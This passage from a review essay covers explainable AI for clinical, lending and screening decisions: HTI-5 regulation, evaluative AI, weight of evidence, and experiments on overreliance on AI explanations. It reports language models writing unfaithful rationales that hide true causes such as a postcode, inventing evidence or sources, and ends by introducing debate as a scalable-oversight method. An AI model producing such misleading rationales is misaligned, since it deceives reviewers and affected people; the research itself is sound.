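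This is weak evidence that the descriptions were useless. The reports came from companies that had to write and maintain the descriptions, and the share of clinicians who read a description is a poor measure of its value. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians, and a committee of ten reads the descriptions before deciding which tools to switch on. Only 0.5% of the clinicians have used the descriptions, but the committee's decisions affect every patient. Under HTI-1, not everybody was expected to make these choices, since systems had to let "a limited set of identified users" select the tools.

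Clinicians may also have ignored the descriptions because the descriptions seldom had information relevant to their individual patients. That could be a reason either to drop the descriptions or to add information about each case. ONC may still be right that nobody had demonstrated a clinical benefit, but it had allowed little time for anyone to do so. A fair test would check whether clinicians or purchasing committees make better decisions with the descriptions than without them.

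ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the HTI-5 proposal as a whole, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate requirements but asked ONC to keep the decision support requirement unchanged.

Legal 500 reports that other commenters objected more broadly that deregulation would move work from suppliers to hospitals and doctors, who would have to check what their software could do and negotiate to keep functions that certification had guaranteed. They added that suppliers might start selling those functions as optional extras. ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for them and might now be able to see what each one cost. That answers the complaint about price, but not the worry that a hospital with little bargaining power may be unable to get the information.

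HTI-5 allows suppliers to describe their models, and some will probably keep their existing descriptions. Developers who want to stay outside FDA's device rules must also still let clinicians review the basis for each recommendation. But a model that predicts missed appointments may not be a medical device, in which case its supplier wouldn't have to meet that condition.

One surviving requirement lets clinicians send electronic feedback about "evidence-based" interventions, a category that excludes predictive models. A doctor can complain this way about a reminder based on a vaccination guideline, but the rule doesn't require a similar option for the readmission warning. Hospitals could ask for one when they renegotiate their contracts. They could also ask suppliers to show the recorded inputs and dates behind each prediction, which HTI-1 never required.

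## Showing evidence for and against without a recommendation

The FDA's criteria assume that software makes a recommendation and a doctor then reviews the reasons for it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving out the recommendation. The doctor names the diagnoses she has in mind, or picks from a list of plausible ones, and the software shows her the evidence for and against each. Miller calls this evaluative AI.

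Miller explains the idea with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends the answer. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never offers an answer. Of more than 100 people who voted at one of his talks, only three preferred Bluster. But people don't always like what helps them, and Miller cites experiments in which the designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least popular.

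He thinks most AI advice resembles Bluster. A doctor who suspects a different diagnosis can ask why the software didn't choose it, but the answer will justify the software's choice. She won't learn what supports her own diagnosis or what counts against the software's.

Miller also argues that evaluative AI suits experts because they tend to narrow the options by intuition and then test what is left. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best.

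Miller sketches a display for diagnosing skin lesions. The software highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, and the doctor opens one of them, basal cell carcinoma. The lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can see that bleeding is one of the points in favour, and she might know that the patient had scratched the lesion, which could explain the bleeding.

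Miller intends this for fairly infrequent decisions with serious consequences, for which a person is accountable and has time to explore the options, so a stroke alarm would be a poor candidate. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) suggests medicine, law and critical infrastructure on similar grounds.

### How much each item counts

A list of points for and against doesn't show how strong each one is. One way to measure this is the weight of evidence, which compares how probable an item is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

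woe(h, x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Here h is the hypothesis and x is the item. The fraction inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio. For example, if 60% of patients with pneumonia have a raised blood marker, compared with 10% of similar patients without pneumonia, the ratio is 6. A ratio above 1 gives a positive weight, which supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative weight.

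By Bayes' rule, each item multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weights can be added up. This works only if the items are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that once you know whether the patient has pneumonia, learning one item doesn't help you predict the others.

In an invented case, a doctor is considering whether a patient has pneumonia. Among similar patients, the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The patient has a raised blood marker, which multiplies the odds by 6, and clear lung sounds, which multiply them by 0.5.

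| | Odds | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Raised blood marker | × 6 | +1.79 |
| Clear lung sounds | × 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Result | 0.75 | −0.29 |

Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

The doctor then discovers the blood sample came from the patient in the next bed. She removes the blood result, which leaves odds of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and a probability of about 11%. If the screen had shown only "pneumonia: 43%", she could have known the blood result was wrong but not whether to lower the figure by two points or thirty.

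Removing the item means treating the blood marker as unknown. If she repeats the test and the result is normal, that is evidence against pneumonia, because 40% of patients with pneumonia have a normal result, compared with 90% of patients without it. The probability then falls further, to about 5%.

The independence assumption can make the estimate wrong. Suppose the software also counts a second blood marker that always rises with the first. The second marker adds no information, but the software multiplies the odds by 6 again and reports 82%. If the doctor removes only the first marker, the estimate falls to 43%. It should be 11%, because both results came from the wrong patient.

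A weight of evidence looks much like a feature attribution, and a bar chart can display either. But a likelihood ratio is a claim about patients, so a hospital can check it by counting how many people with and without pneumonia had the raised marker.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, add a multiplier to each weight so that a person can discount an item without deleting it:

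total weight = γ₁ × woe(h, x₁) + γ₂ × woe(h, x₂) + …

A multiplier of 0 removes an item. In their example, a clinician ignores dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, even though the model gives the hair a high weight. A multiplier of 0.5 would suit a doctor who half-trusts a result. The formula doesn't show whether 0.5 is right, but a colleague can at least see what she changed.

### Two experiments with different results

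Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 people recruited online, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights, but not the prediction or which price the weights referred to. The third group saw the weights for all three prices and no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model's prediction was wrong for half of them.

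| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with correct predictions | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw evidence for all three prices were much less likely to agree with a wrong prediction than people who saw a recommendation, and somewhat more likely to disagree with a correct one. They were also better at distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones: they agreed with correct predictions 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw a recommendation. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they took.

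The third group's Brier score was significantly better than the other two groups'. This score averages the squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. People can improve their score by being less confident in their wrong answers as well as by getting more answers right, so the result doesn't show that the third group chose the correct price more often. Even this group scored slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by always claiming to be 50% sure.

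In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their answers. For 10 of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence for all three prices mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. Some noticed that the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong, which a single recommendation would have hidden. People who saw weights without knowing which price the weights referred to often ignored them.

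The evidence could still mislead. For one house, the display showed only positive evidence for "medium" and strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw it chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Leaving out the recommendation didn't help, because anybody could infer it from the bars.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. In the preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each stranger, such as age, education and working hours, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. In the evaluative version, participants could press two buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income.

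| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per stranger |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in the Brier score were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse. But there was no sign that it improved them either, and people took significantly longer with it than with a recommendation alone. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened both sides of the evidence for every stranger.

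People with AI help also seemed to think less about the strangers. When describing how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one of the facts, compared with 55% of the evaluative group. Kornowicz suggests that those with AI help may have left some of the thinking to the AI, which Miller hoped to prevent.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues showed the evidence from the start. Their model was wrong half the time, whereas Kornowicz's was correct for 15 of the 20 strangers in the pool. Kornowicz also used SHAP, a feature-attribution method, instead of weights of evidence.

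Neither experiment tested the situation of the doctor with the mislabelled blood sample. The participants knew only what the screen showed them about a house or a stranger, so they could not discover that an item was wrong.

### Comparing the AI's choice with a likely human one

Another approach keeps the recommendation but compares it with an answer the person may have had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters.

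One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable for her. The contrastive version says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out points on which the two exercises don't differ. The researchers trained a second model to predict the popular answer, using choices other people had made without AI.

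Participants completed five tasks alone, then 14 with or without AI, then another five alone. The AI was right in ten of the 14 tasks.

| What people saw | Accuracy during the 14 tasks | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with the predicted human answer | 56% | 47% |
| Comparison with the person's own answer, given first | 57% | 43% |

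The later accuracy figures adjust for how well people did at the start. People who had seen the AI's choice compared with a predicted answer did significantly better alone than people who had seen ordinary explanations. Accuracy was 41% for people who had seen the AI's choice compared with a random exercise, but the evidence that a predicted answer works better than a random one was weak. People who had to answer first felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the comparison before deciding.

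This result is useful if you worry that people lose their skills by relying on AI. Allegheny County's experienced screeners had learned to judge referrals before they had a score, and newer staff may need another way to learn. However, Buçinca and colleagues measured learning immediately after the tasks, so the improvement might not last. They also excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups that used AI, which makes the comparison with the group without AI less reliable. The comparison between types of explanation doesn't have this problem.

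The contrastive explanations didn't help people reject wrong advice. Overreliance was 58% with both the predicted comparison and ordinary explanations. The experiment's design may be partly responsible. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that people were most likely to choose by mistake. The explanation compared this exercise only with another wrong one, and still argued for the AI's choice.

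A contrastive explanation can still give a reviewer something specific to dispute. If Natalie's trainer knows that she already does yoga four times a week, he can object that flexibility should count for less, and the explanation already includes the point that resistance training may be better for muscle. Buçinca and colleagues want researchers to test comparisons in which the alternative is better than the AI's choice.

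### Disputing an item, its weight or the ranking

Weights of evidence connect each item directly to a hypothesis, but some connections are indirect. In medicine, for example, a test result may support a diagnosis, which supports a treatment, while another fact casts doubt on the test. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose representing these connections as a network of arguments.

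In their example, symptoms and test results support or attack possible diagnoses, such as viral pneumonia or asthma, and the diagnoses support or attack treatments. Each argument and each link starts with a weight between 0 and 1. The software calculates every argument's final strength from its initial weight and the strengths of the arguments for and against it. If all arguments start at 0.5 and all links at 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, followed by a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, at 0.31.

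A doctor could challenge this ranking in several ways:

- **An item of evidence:** The positive virus test belongs to another patient. She can add this fact as an argument against the test result, so the next doctor sees both the result and the reason to ignore it.
- **A weight:** She accepts that the patient has a cough but thinks it says little about asthma, so she reduces the weight of that link.
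- **The ranking:** The patient is allergic to the antibiotic. She adds the allergy as an argument against that treatment, and it drops below the antiviral drug.

Yin and colleagues also set out conditions for a fair ranking. For example, adding evidence in favour of an option should never lower its rank, and two options with identical evidence should rank equally. Several existing methods satisfy both conditions. Small changes in the evidence also shouldn't reorder the whole list, but it is unclear whether existing methods guarantee this.

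The final strengths are harder to check than probabilities. If a hospital's software gives many patients a 43% probability of pneumonia, the hospital can see whether about 43% of them have it. It can't check a strength of 0.40 for antibiotics this way, because the strength isn't a prediction of how often something will happen. A doctor who thinks a link should weigh 0.3 instead of 0.5 may therefore be unable to show that she is right, unless the weights come from patient data.

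Yin and colleagues point to methods that calculate which weights would have to change to give an option a desired strength. Such a method could show a doctor that her preferred treatment would come first only if she ignored two test results. But she could also use it to adjust the weights until that treatment comes first. The software should at least require a reason for each change.

This is a position paper, and Yin and colleagues haven't tested the system on users. They assume somebody has already built the network correctly, which they acknowledge is a major difficulty. They also warn that people may add misleading evidence, and suggest limiting who can contribute or giving less weight to less trusted sources.

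### Who chooses the evidence

Software can steer people without making a recommendation. Miller's skin-lesion display highlights three of seven diagnoses, so a doctor may never look at the other four. Ranking the diagnoses steers the doctor even more strongly. Miller warns that showing a probability for each option could make people fixate on the most likely one, just as a recommendation does. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues instead let users explore all the possible outcomes, with a language model writing the points for and against, but this gives users more to read.

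Choosing which items to show is just as important. Suppose the pneumonia display omits nine minor findings, each of which multiplies the odds by 0.9. Each seems too minor to show, but together they would reduce the probability from 43% to about 23%. The display should therefore show the combined weight of everything it omits and let users open a list of those items.

Some evidence is also hard to check even when the display includes it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that finds visual concepts in a photograph of a skin lesion and shows how they count for or against each diagnosis. A doctor using such a tool has to check both that each concept is present in the photograph and that it deserves the weight the tool gives it.

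### Effort and lost accuracy

Miller expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort than a recommendation, and worries that people who ignore explanations will ignore evidence too. Kornowicz's results support the second concern more than the first. Many participants didn't open all the evidence, but the evaluative group reported no greater workload and took only about ten seconds longer per stranger than people who saw just a recommendation. For a benefits officer with 60 claims a day, that would add ten minutes. Checking a bank statement or calling a laboratory would take much longer, so the total time added depends on how often the evidence gives her a reason to do so.

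A bigger problem is that a good recommendation is often worth following. Le and colleagues used a model that was wrong half the time, so any display that made people less likely to agree with it had an advantage. The table applies their participants' rates to 100 predictions from a model with the same accuracy and from a more accurate one.

| Model's accuracy | What people see | Correct predictions rejected | Wrong predictions accepted | Total |
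|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Recommendation | 9 | 37 | 46 |
| 50% | Evidence for all options | 12 | 27 | 39 |
| 90% | Recommendation | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| 90% | Evidence for all options | 22 | 5 | 27 |

On these figures, showing the recommendation produces fewer errors once the model is right more than about 76% of the time. The break-even point could be lower, because somebody who rejects a wrong price may choose another wrong one. People might also behave differently with a model they knew was 90% accurate. But simply copying that model would produce only ten errors in 100 decisions, fewer than with either display.

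This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. With the 90% model, showing evidence for all the options leads people to reject about six more correct predictions and accept about two fewer wrong ones. Showing all the evidence is still better if accepting a wrong prediction does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which could be true of a missed cancer but probably isn't true of a mispriced house.

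The software could also show a recommendation in some cases and only the evidence in others. Kornowicz describes an experiment in which people saw the AI's recommendation when it was more likely to be correct and only an explanation otherwise, which reduced overreliance. But if a blood sample is mislabelled and the software has no record of the error, it may be most confident in the case where the doctor needs to object. She should be able to see and remove the blood result whether or not the software shows a recommended diagnosis.

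## Written rationales and checkable sources from language models

A doctor who suspects that a blood result belongs to another patient still has to call the laboratory to find out. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes such checks easier. Language models are a difficult case for this theory because they usually give reasons for an answer, whether or not anyone asks, and those reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

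### The cost of checking

If an AI's only answer is that there is a way through a maze, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with a class of computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

If people can check answers reliably, even a poor AI is useful. Let p be the share of problems the AI gets right and h the share a person gets right alone. If she can always tell when the AI is wrong, and then solves the problem herself, their expected accuracy together is

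p + (1 − p) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI classifies 10% of images correctly, and a person called Avery classifies 80% correctly. Together they reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, which is better than either alone.

Fok and Weld looked at 29 tasks from earlier experiments to see whether explanations helped a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In 24 of the tasks, they judged that the explanation didn't let people check the answer, usually because it was a feature attribution. None of those 24 showed this benefit. In the other five, where people could check the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

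The split is suspiciously neat, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published. They also count the sepsis study as a failure, although nobody could determine which treatments were right. A stronger test would vary the effort needed to check an explanation and hold everything else fixed.

Some answers are hard to check no matter how they are explained. A valid route through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but if the proposed route crosses a wall, there may still be another way out. Predictions about people are even harder to check. A loan officer can't know today whether an applicant will repay next year, though she can check whether the applicant still owes the €1,900 listed in the bank's file. For most decisions that people want to contest, an explanation can at best let them check the facts behind a prediction.

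### Routes through a wall

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route it gave as an explanation went through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
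|---|---|
| They highlighted the AI's route on the maze. | No clear change in small and medium mazes, but less overreliance in the largest |
| They wrote the route out as "left, up, right" and so on. | More than with the highlighted route, and about the same as with no explanation |
| They turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. | None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. |
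| They raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents. | Less overreliance |

The written route contained the same information as the highlighted one but took much more work to follow. The highlighted route made no difference in small mazes, presumably because people could solve those at a glance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. If the AI is wrong about one maze in five, someone who always copies it loses an average of 10 cents per maze (0.20 × 50 cents) at the higher bonus and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Few people would trace a route through a 50-by-50 grid to avoid the smaller loss.

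This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but the maze task favors explanations because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model can justify a wrong answer with a paragraph that has no mistake as obvious as a line through a wall.

### A claim about Neptune

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to judge claims with help from ChatGPT. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations* reproduces this claim as an example for designers. ChatGPT's explanation correctly called it true. The software had also retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and the table compares the explanation with the first passage, in the shortened form that Microsoft prints.

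| Statement in the explanation | What the passage shows |
|---|---|
| Voyager 2 flew past Neptune on 25 August 1989. | A spacecraft flew past on 25 August. The excerpt gives neither its name nor the year. |
| No other spacecraft has visited. | Nothing. The passage describes one visit and doesn't rule out others. |
| Neptune has 14 known moons. | Nothing. It names two moons, Nereid and Triton. |
| Fourteen is more than 13. | The reader needs no source for this. |

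The passage is about the right event but supports very little of the explanation. Participants saw ten passages for each claim, and the other nine may have contained the missing facts.

The researchers also had ChatGPT write an argument that the same claim was false. It cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had visited, then wrote that having 14 moons contradicted the claim of "more than 13". A reader can see that both steps are wrong without knowing any astronomy.

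A written rationale can therefore let a reader check whether the conclusion follows from the facts, but she usually needs a source to check the facts themselves. If ChatGPT had written that Neptune has 12 moons and so the claim was false, the reasoning would have been valid even though the number of moons was wrong.

### Explanations against Wikipedia

Si and colleagues recruited 80 people online and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to be misleading. The model, GPT-3.5, is several generations old. It read ten passages before explaining each claim and reached the right conclusion on 78% of the claims.

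The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly. The columns group the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation was right, even for the groups that didn't see it.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
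| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 74% of claims correctly overall and took about one minute per claim. People who read the passages were about as accurate, at 73%, but took two and a half minutes. However, when an explanation was wrong, its readers accepted it 65% of the time, and did worse on those claims than people who had no help. They would have scored slightly better overall, at about 78%, if they had always agreed with ChatGPT.

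Giving people both the passages and the explanation made checking neither fast nor reliable. They took 2.7 minutes per claim and still accepted 57% of the wrong explanations. Si and colleagues write in their introduction that the combination significantly reduced overreliance, but their own test doesn't support this. People rejected 43% of the wrong explanations when they had both, compared with 35% when they had the explanation alone, and the difference was not significant. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

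Giving people arguments on both sides, as in a one-round debate, helped them resist the wrong explanations but also made them doubt the right ones, so accuracy across all the claims would have been only about 69%.

A display of evidence for and against a diagnosis can use real test results on both sides, but a language model that has to defend a false claim may invent evidence. For example, ChatGPT produced arguments for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. Both arguments gave his total as 2,326, but the one in favour ranked him third and the one against ranked him fifth. The correct rank was fifth, which a reader could not tell from the two arguments alone.

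People who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. When they also had the passages, they mostly relied on those. But the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. These claims were harder to check, and ChatGPT was right about only 68% of them, compared with 80% of the rest.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from the effect of sources. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from Theta, a fictional AI that was right half the time. The explanations came from GPT-4o, and the sources were three links the researchers took from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

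| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources did what a reviewer needs, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

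People could not tell good explanations from bad ones. When there were no sources, they rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. The explanation also made them less curious. When the answer was right, the share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28%.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two thirds, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million. Dividing the first by the second gives about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so the difference could partly reflect the three questions themselves.

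Kim and colleagues suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions. Like the blue line in the maze, the highlighting makes a mistake visible to someone who wasn't looking for it. The software can't help when an explanation is consistent but false.

### When a citation is evidence

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source, and participants opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have.

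People saw a wrong answer with linked sources 616 times. They opened a source in 154 of these cases, reaching the right answer in 37% of them (about 57) and following the wrong one in the rest. In the other 462 cases, they were right 24% of the time (about 112). People were right more often when they opened a source, but this may be because careful people opened more sources.

The links in this experiment were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues confirmed that all of them were real and relevant, and that most of the information was accurate. They cite other research in which AI search engines often made statements their sources didn't support, and a chatbot invented sources. Several participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so a useless link could mislead people.

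A language model can cite a source accurately when the source itself is wrong. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan to an applicant who has paid off her car. It writes that her debt payments are €1,900 a month and links to the bank's file, which still counts the car payments. The loan officer opens the link and finds €1,900, which confirms only that the model copied the figure correctly. To check the figure itself, the officer needs the car lender's statement, or at least the date of the bank's record.

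A citation is evidence only if the reader opens it, the source supports the statement, and the source doesn't share the error. Software can make checking easier by showing the relevant sentence from the source beside the statement it supports. It should copy that sentence directly from the document, because a language model can misquote. For the benefit claimant with the broken wrist, the first screen could show the line of the insurer's letter that describes the payment.

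Reviewers also need a reason to read explanations. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers. They could choose to see why an AI rated one borrower as riskier than another, and the explanation might have revealed that race or gender influenced the rating. They often chose not to see it, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment. In the maze experiment, a larger bonus made people more careful because checking helped them earn it. Chan's lending officers could earn their bonuses by following the AI, and an explanation might have made them uncomfortable doing so.

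### Screening innovations

A judgement that an invention isn't promising enough is harder to check than a claim about planets or populations, which somebody can look up. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane and colleagues (2025) studied such judgements in a real competition for solutions to global health problems. Seventy-two experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community screened 48 submissions.

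The competition was run with MIT Solve, a social innovation programme. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. One group of screeners had no AI, another saw only the recommendations, and a third also saw a written rationale for each.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports the results from the latest version of the study. The researchers measured quality against an independent expert panel's decisions.

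| What screeners saw | Agreement with the AI | Quality, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Higher | Better |
| Recommendation and rationale | Higher still | No improvement |

The rationales had the most effect when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Screeners followed more of these recommendations, including wrong ones, and so turned down ideas that the panel would have advanced. Lane and colleagues found that rationales reduced "productive overrides", their term for cases where a person correctly rejects bad advice.

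This fits the fact-checking results, but it is uncertain how much the rationales harmed the decisions. Wright gives no effect sizes. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than with none, and the title of the 2025 version was more favourable to rationales. The plan recorded in the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers register their trials, was for about 400 participants, but 228 took part. The evidence that rationales increase agreement is stronger than the evidence that they cancel the benefit of the recommendation.

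The expert panel could also have been wrong, which is hard to check. If a screener rejects an idea and nobody builds it, there is no outcome to compare with the decision.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that screening software should withhold rationales altogether. That seems right only for rationales that screeners can't check against the application. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting a solar-powered vaccine refrigerator because "the team has tested it only in a laboratory". The software could show every passage in the application that mentions testing, including one on page 7 about a trial in 11 rural clinics, and the screener could reject the rationale in a few seconds. But if the rationale is that "the idea lacks transformative potential", no passage could settle the matter, and the rationale can only persuade. A designer could keep checkable rationales, shown with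 the relevant passages, and drop the others.

The same paper suggests having the AI write the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it. This might correct a tendency to dwell on what could go wrong, but the screener would then have to check that case.

### More accurate models

The language models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. There is less evidence about how people respond to the newer models' explanations. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study of doctors and laypeople published in August 2026. The study suggests that explaining an AI's recommendation can backfire in some situations.

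Better models would reduce the number of errors that reviewers accept, even if reviewers got no better at spotting them. If people accept 65% of wrong explanations, as in the experiment with Wikipedia, they will accept about 14 errors in every 100 answers from a model that is wrong 22% of the time, and about three from a model that is wrong 5% of the time. Those three may be harder to catch, because a better model is presumably less likely to contradict itself, and contradictions were the clue people used most when they had no sources.

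Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is the sensible strategy, so they would not blame a reviewer for accepting its answer even in the rare case where it is wrong. This is a fair objection to judging reviewers by individual outcomes, but it doesn't help the person whose case was the exception, who needs something she can check and dispute.

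### Why a rationale may not be the real reason

Readers often take a written rationale as a report of how the model reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers, and only three firmly rejected the idea.

A language model writes a response piece by piece, and each piece has to fit the text before it. If a response begins with "refuse", the model can continue with any plausible reasons for refusing. Those reasons may not include whatever made "refuse" the likely first word. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning can influence the answer but may still omit something that influenced the answer more.

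A language model's explanation can have little connection to how the answer was chosen. To make their materials, Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT that an answer was correct and asked it why, once with the right answer to each question and once with the wrong one. It produced a fluent explanation each time. Neither explanation could have described how ChatGPT chose the answer, because the researchers had chosen it.

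A bank can test the rationales that a language model writes for its loan decisions by submitting two applications that are identical except for the postcode. If the model approves one and refuses the other, and the refusal mentions only debt, the rationale has left out the postcode, which made the difference. A loan officer who reads only the refusal can't discover the omission. The test can expose only omissions that the bank thinks to look for, so passing it doesn't prove that a rationale is complete.

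Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether people can check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes the model's actual reasoning. If a model's rationale for refusing a loan cites an unpaid debt, and a bank statement shows that the applicant has paid it, the loan officer has grounds to override the refusal, whatever actually caused the model's output. A faithful explanation can be useless to her if, for example, it is a list of thousands of numerical weights.

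Faithfulness matters more to the loan applicant. If the model refused her because of her postcode but the rationale cites her debts, she may spend a month proving that she paid them, and the bank may then rerun the model and refuse her again. She would also have no reason to suspect discrimination. American lenders must give the true principal reasons for a refusal, and the European Court of Justice requires companies to explain the principles they actually applied. A lender therefore can't assume that forwarding a language model's explanation of its own decision meets either duty.

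## Debate and critique by a second model

A language model can usually produce reasons for a wrong answer, so asking it to explain itself is a poor way to find its mistakes. A reviewer can instead have a second model look for mistakes. In debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. In critique, one model lists the faults in an output, often another model's, and a person checks the list.

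Researchers developed debate and critique for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. They theorized that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so a judge who couldn't answer a question alone might still recognize which side was right.

### Quotations from a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, one of them correct, but not the story. Two copies of a model had the full text, and each defended one answer. In each of three rounds, both copies wrote up to 150 words at the same time, and from the second round on they replied to each other's earlier arguments.

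Whenever a debater quoted the story, software searched the text for those exact words and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

One study compared debate with a single adviser, which had the same text and quotation tool as the debaters but defended only one answer. The adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

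| What human judges had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 60% |
| A single adviser | 78% |
| A debate | 88% |

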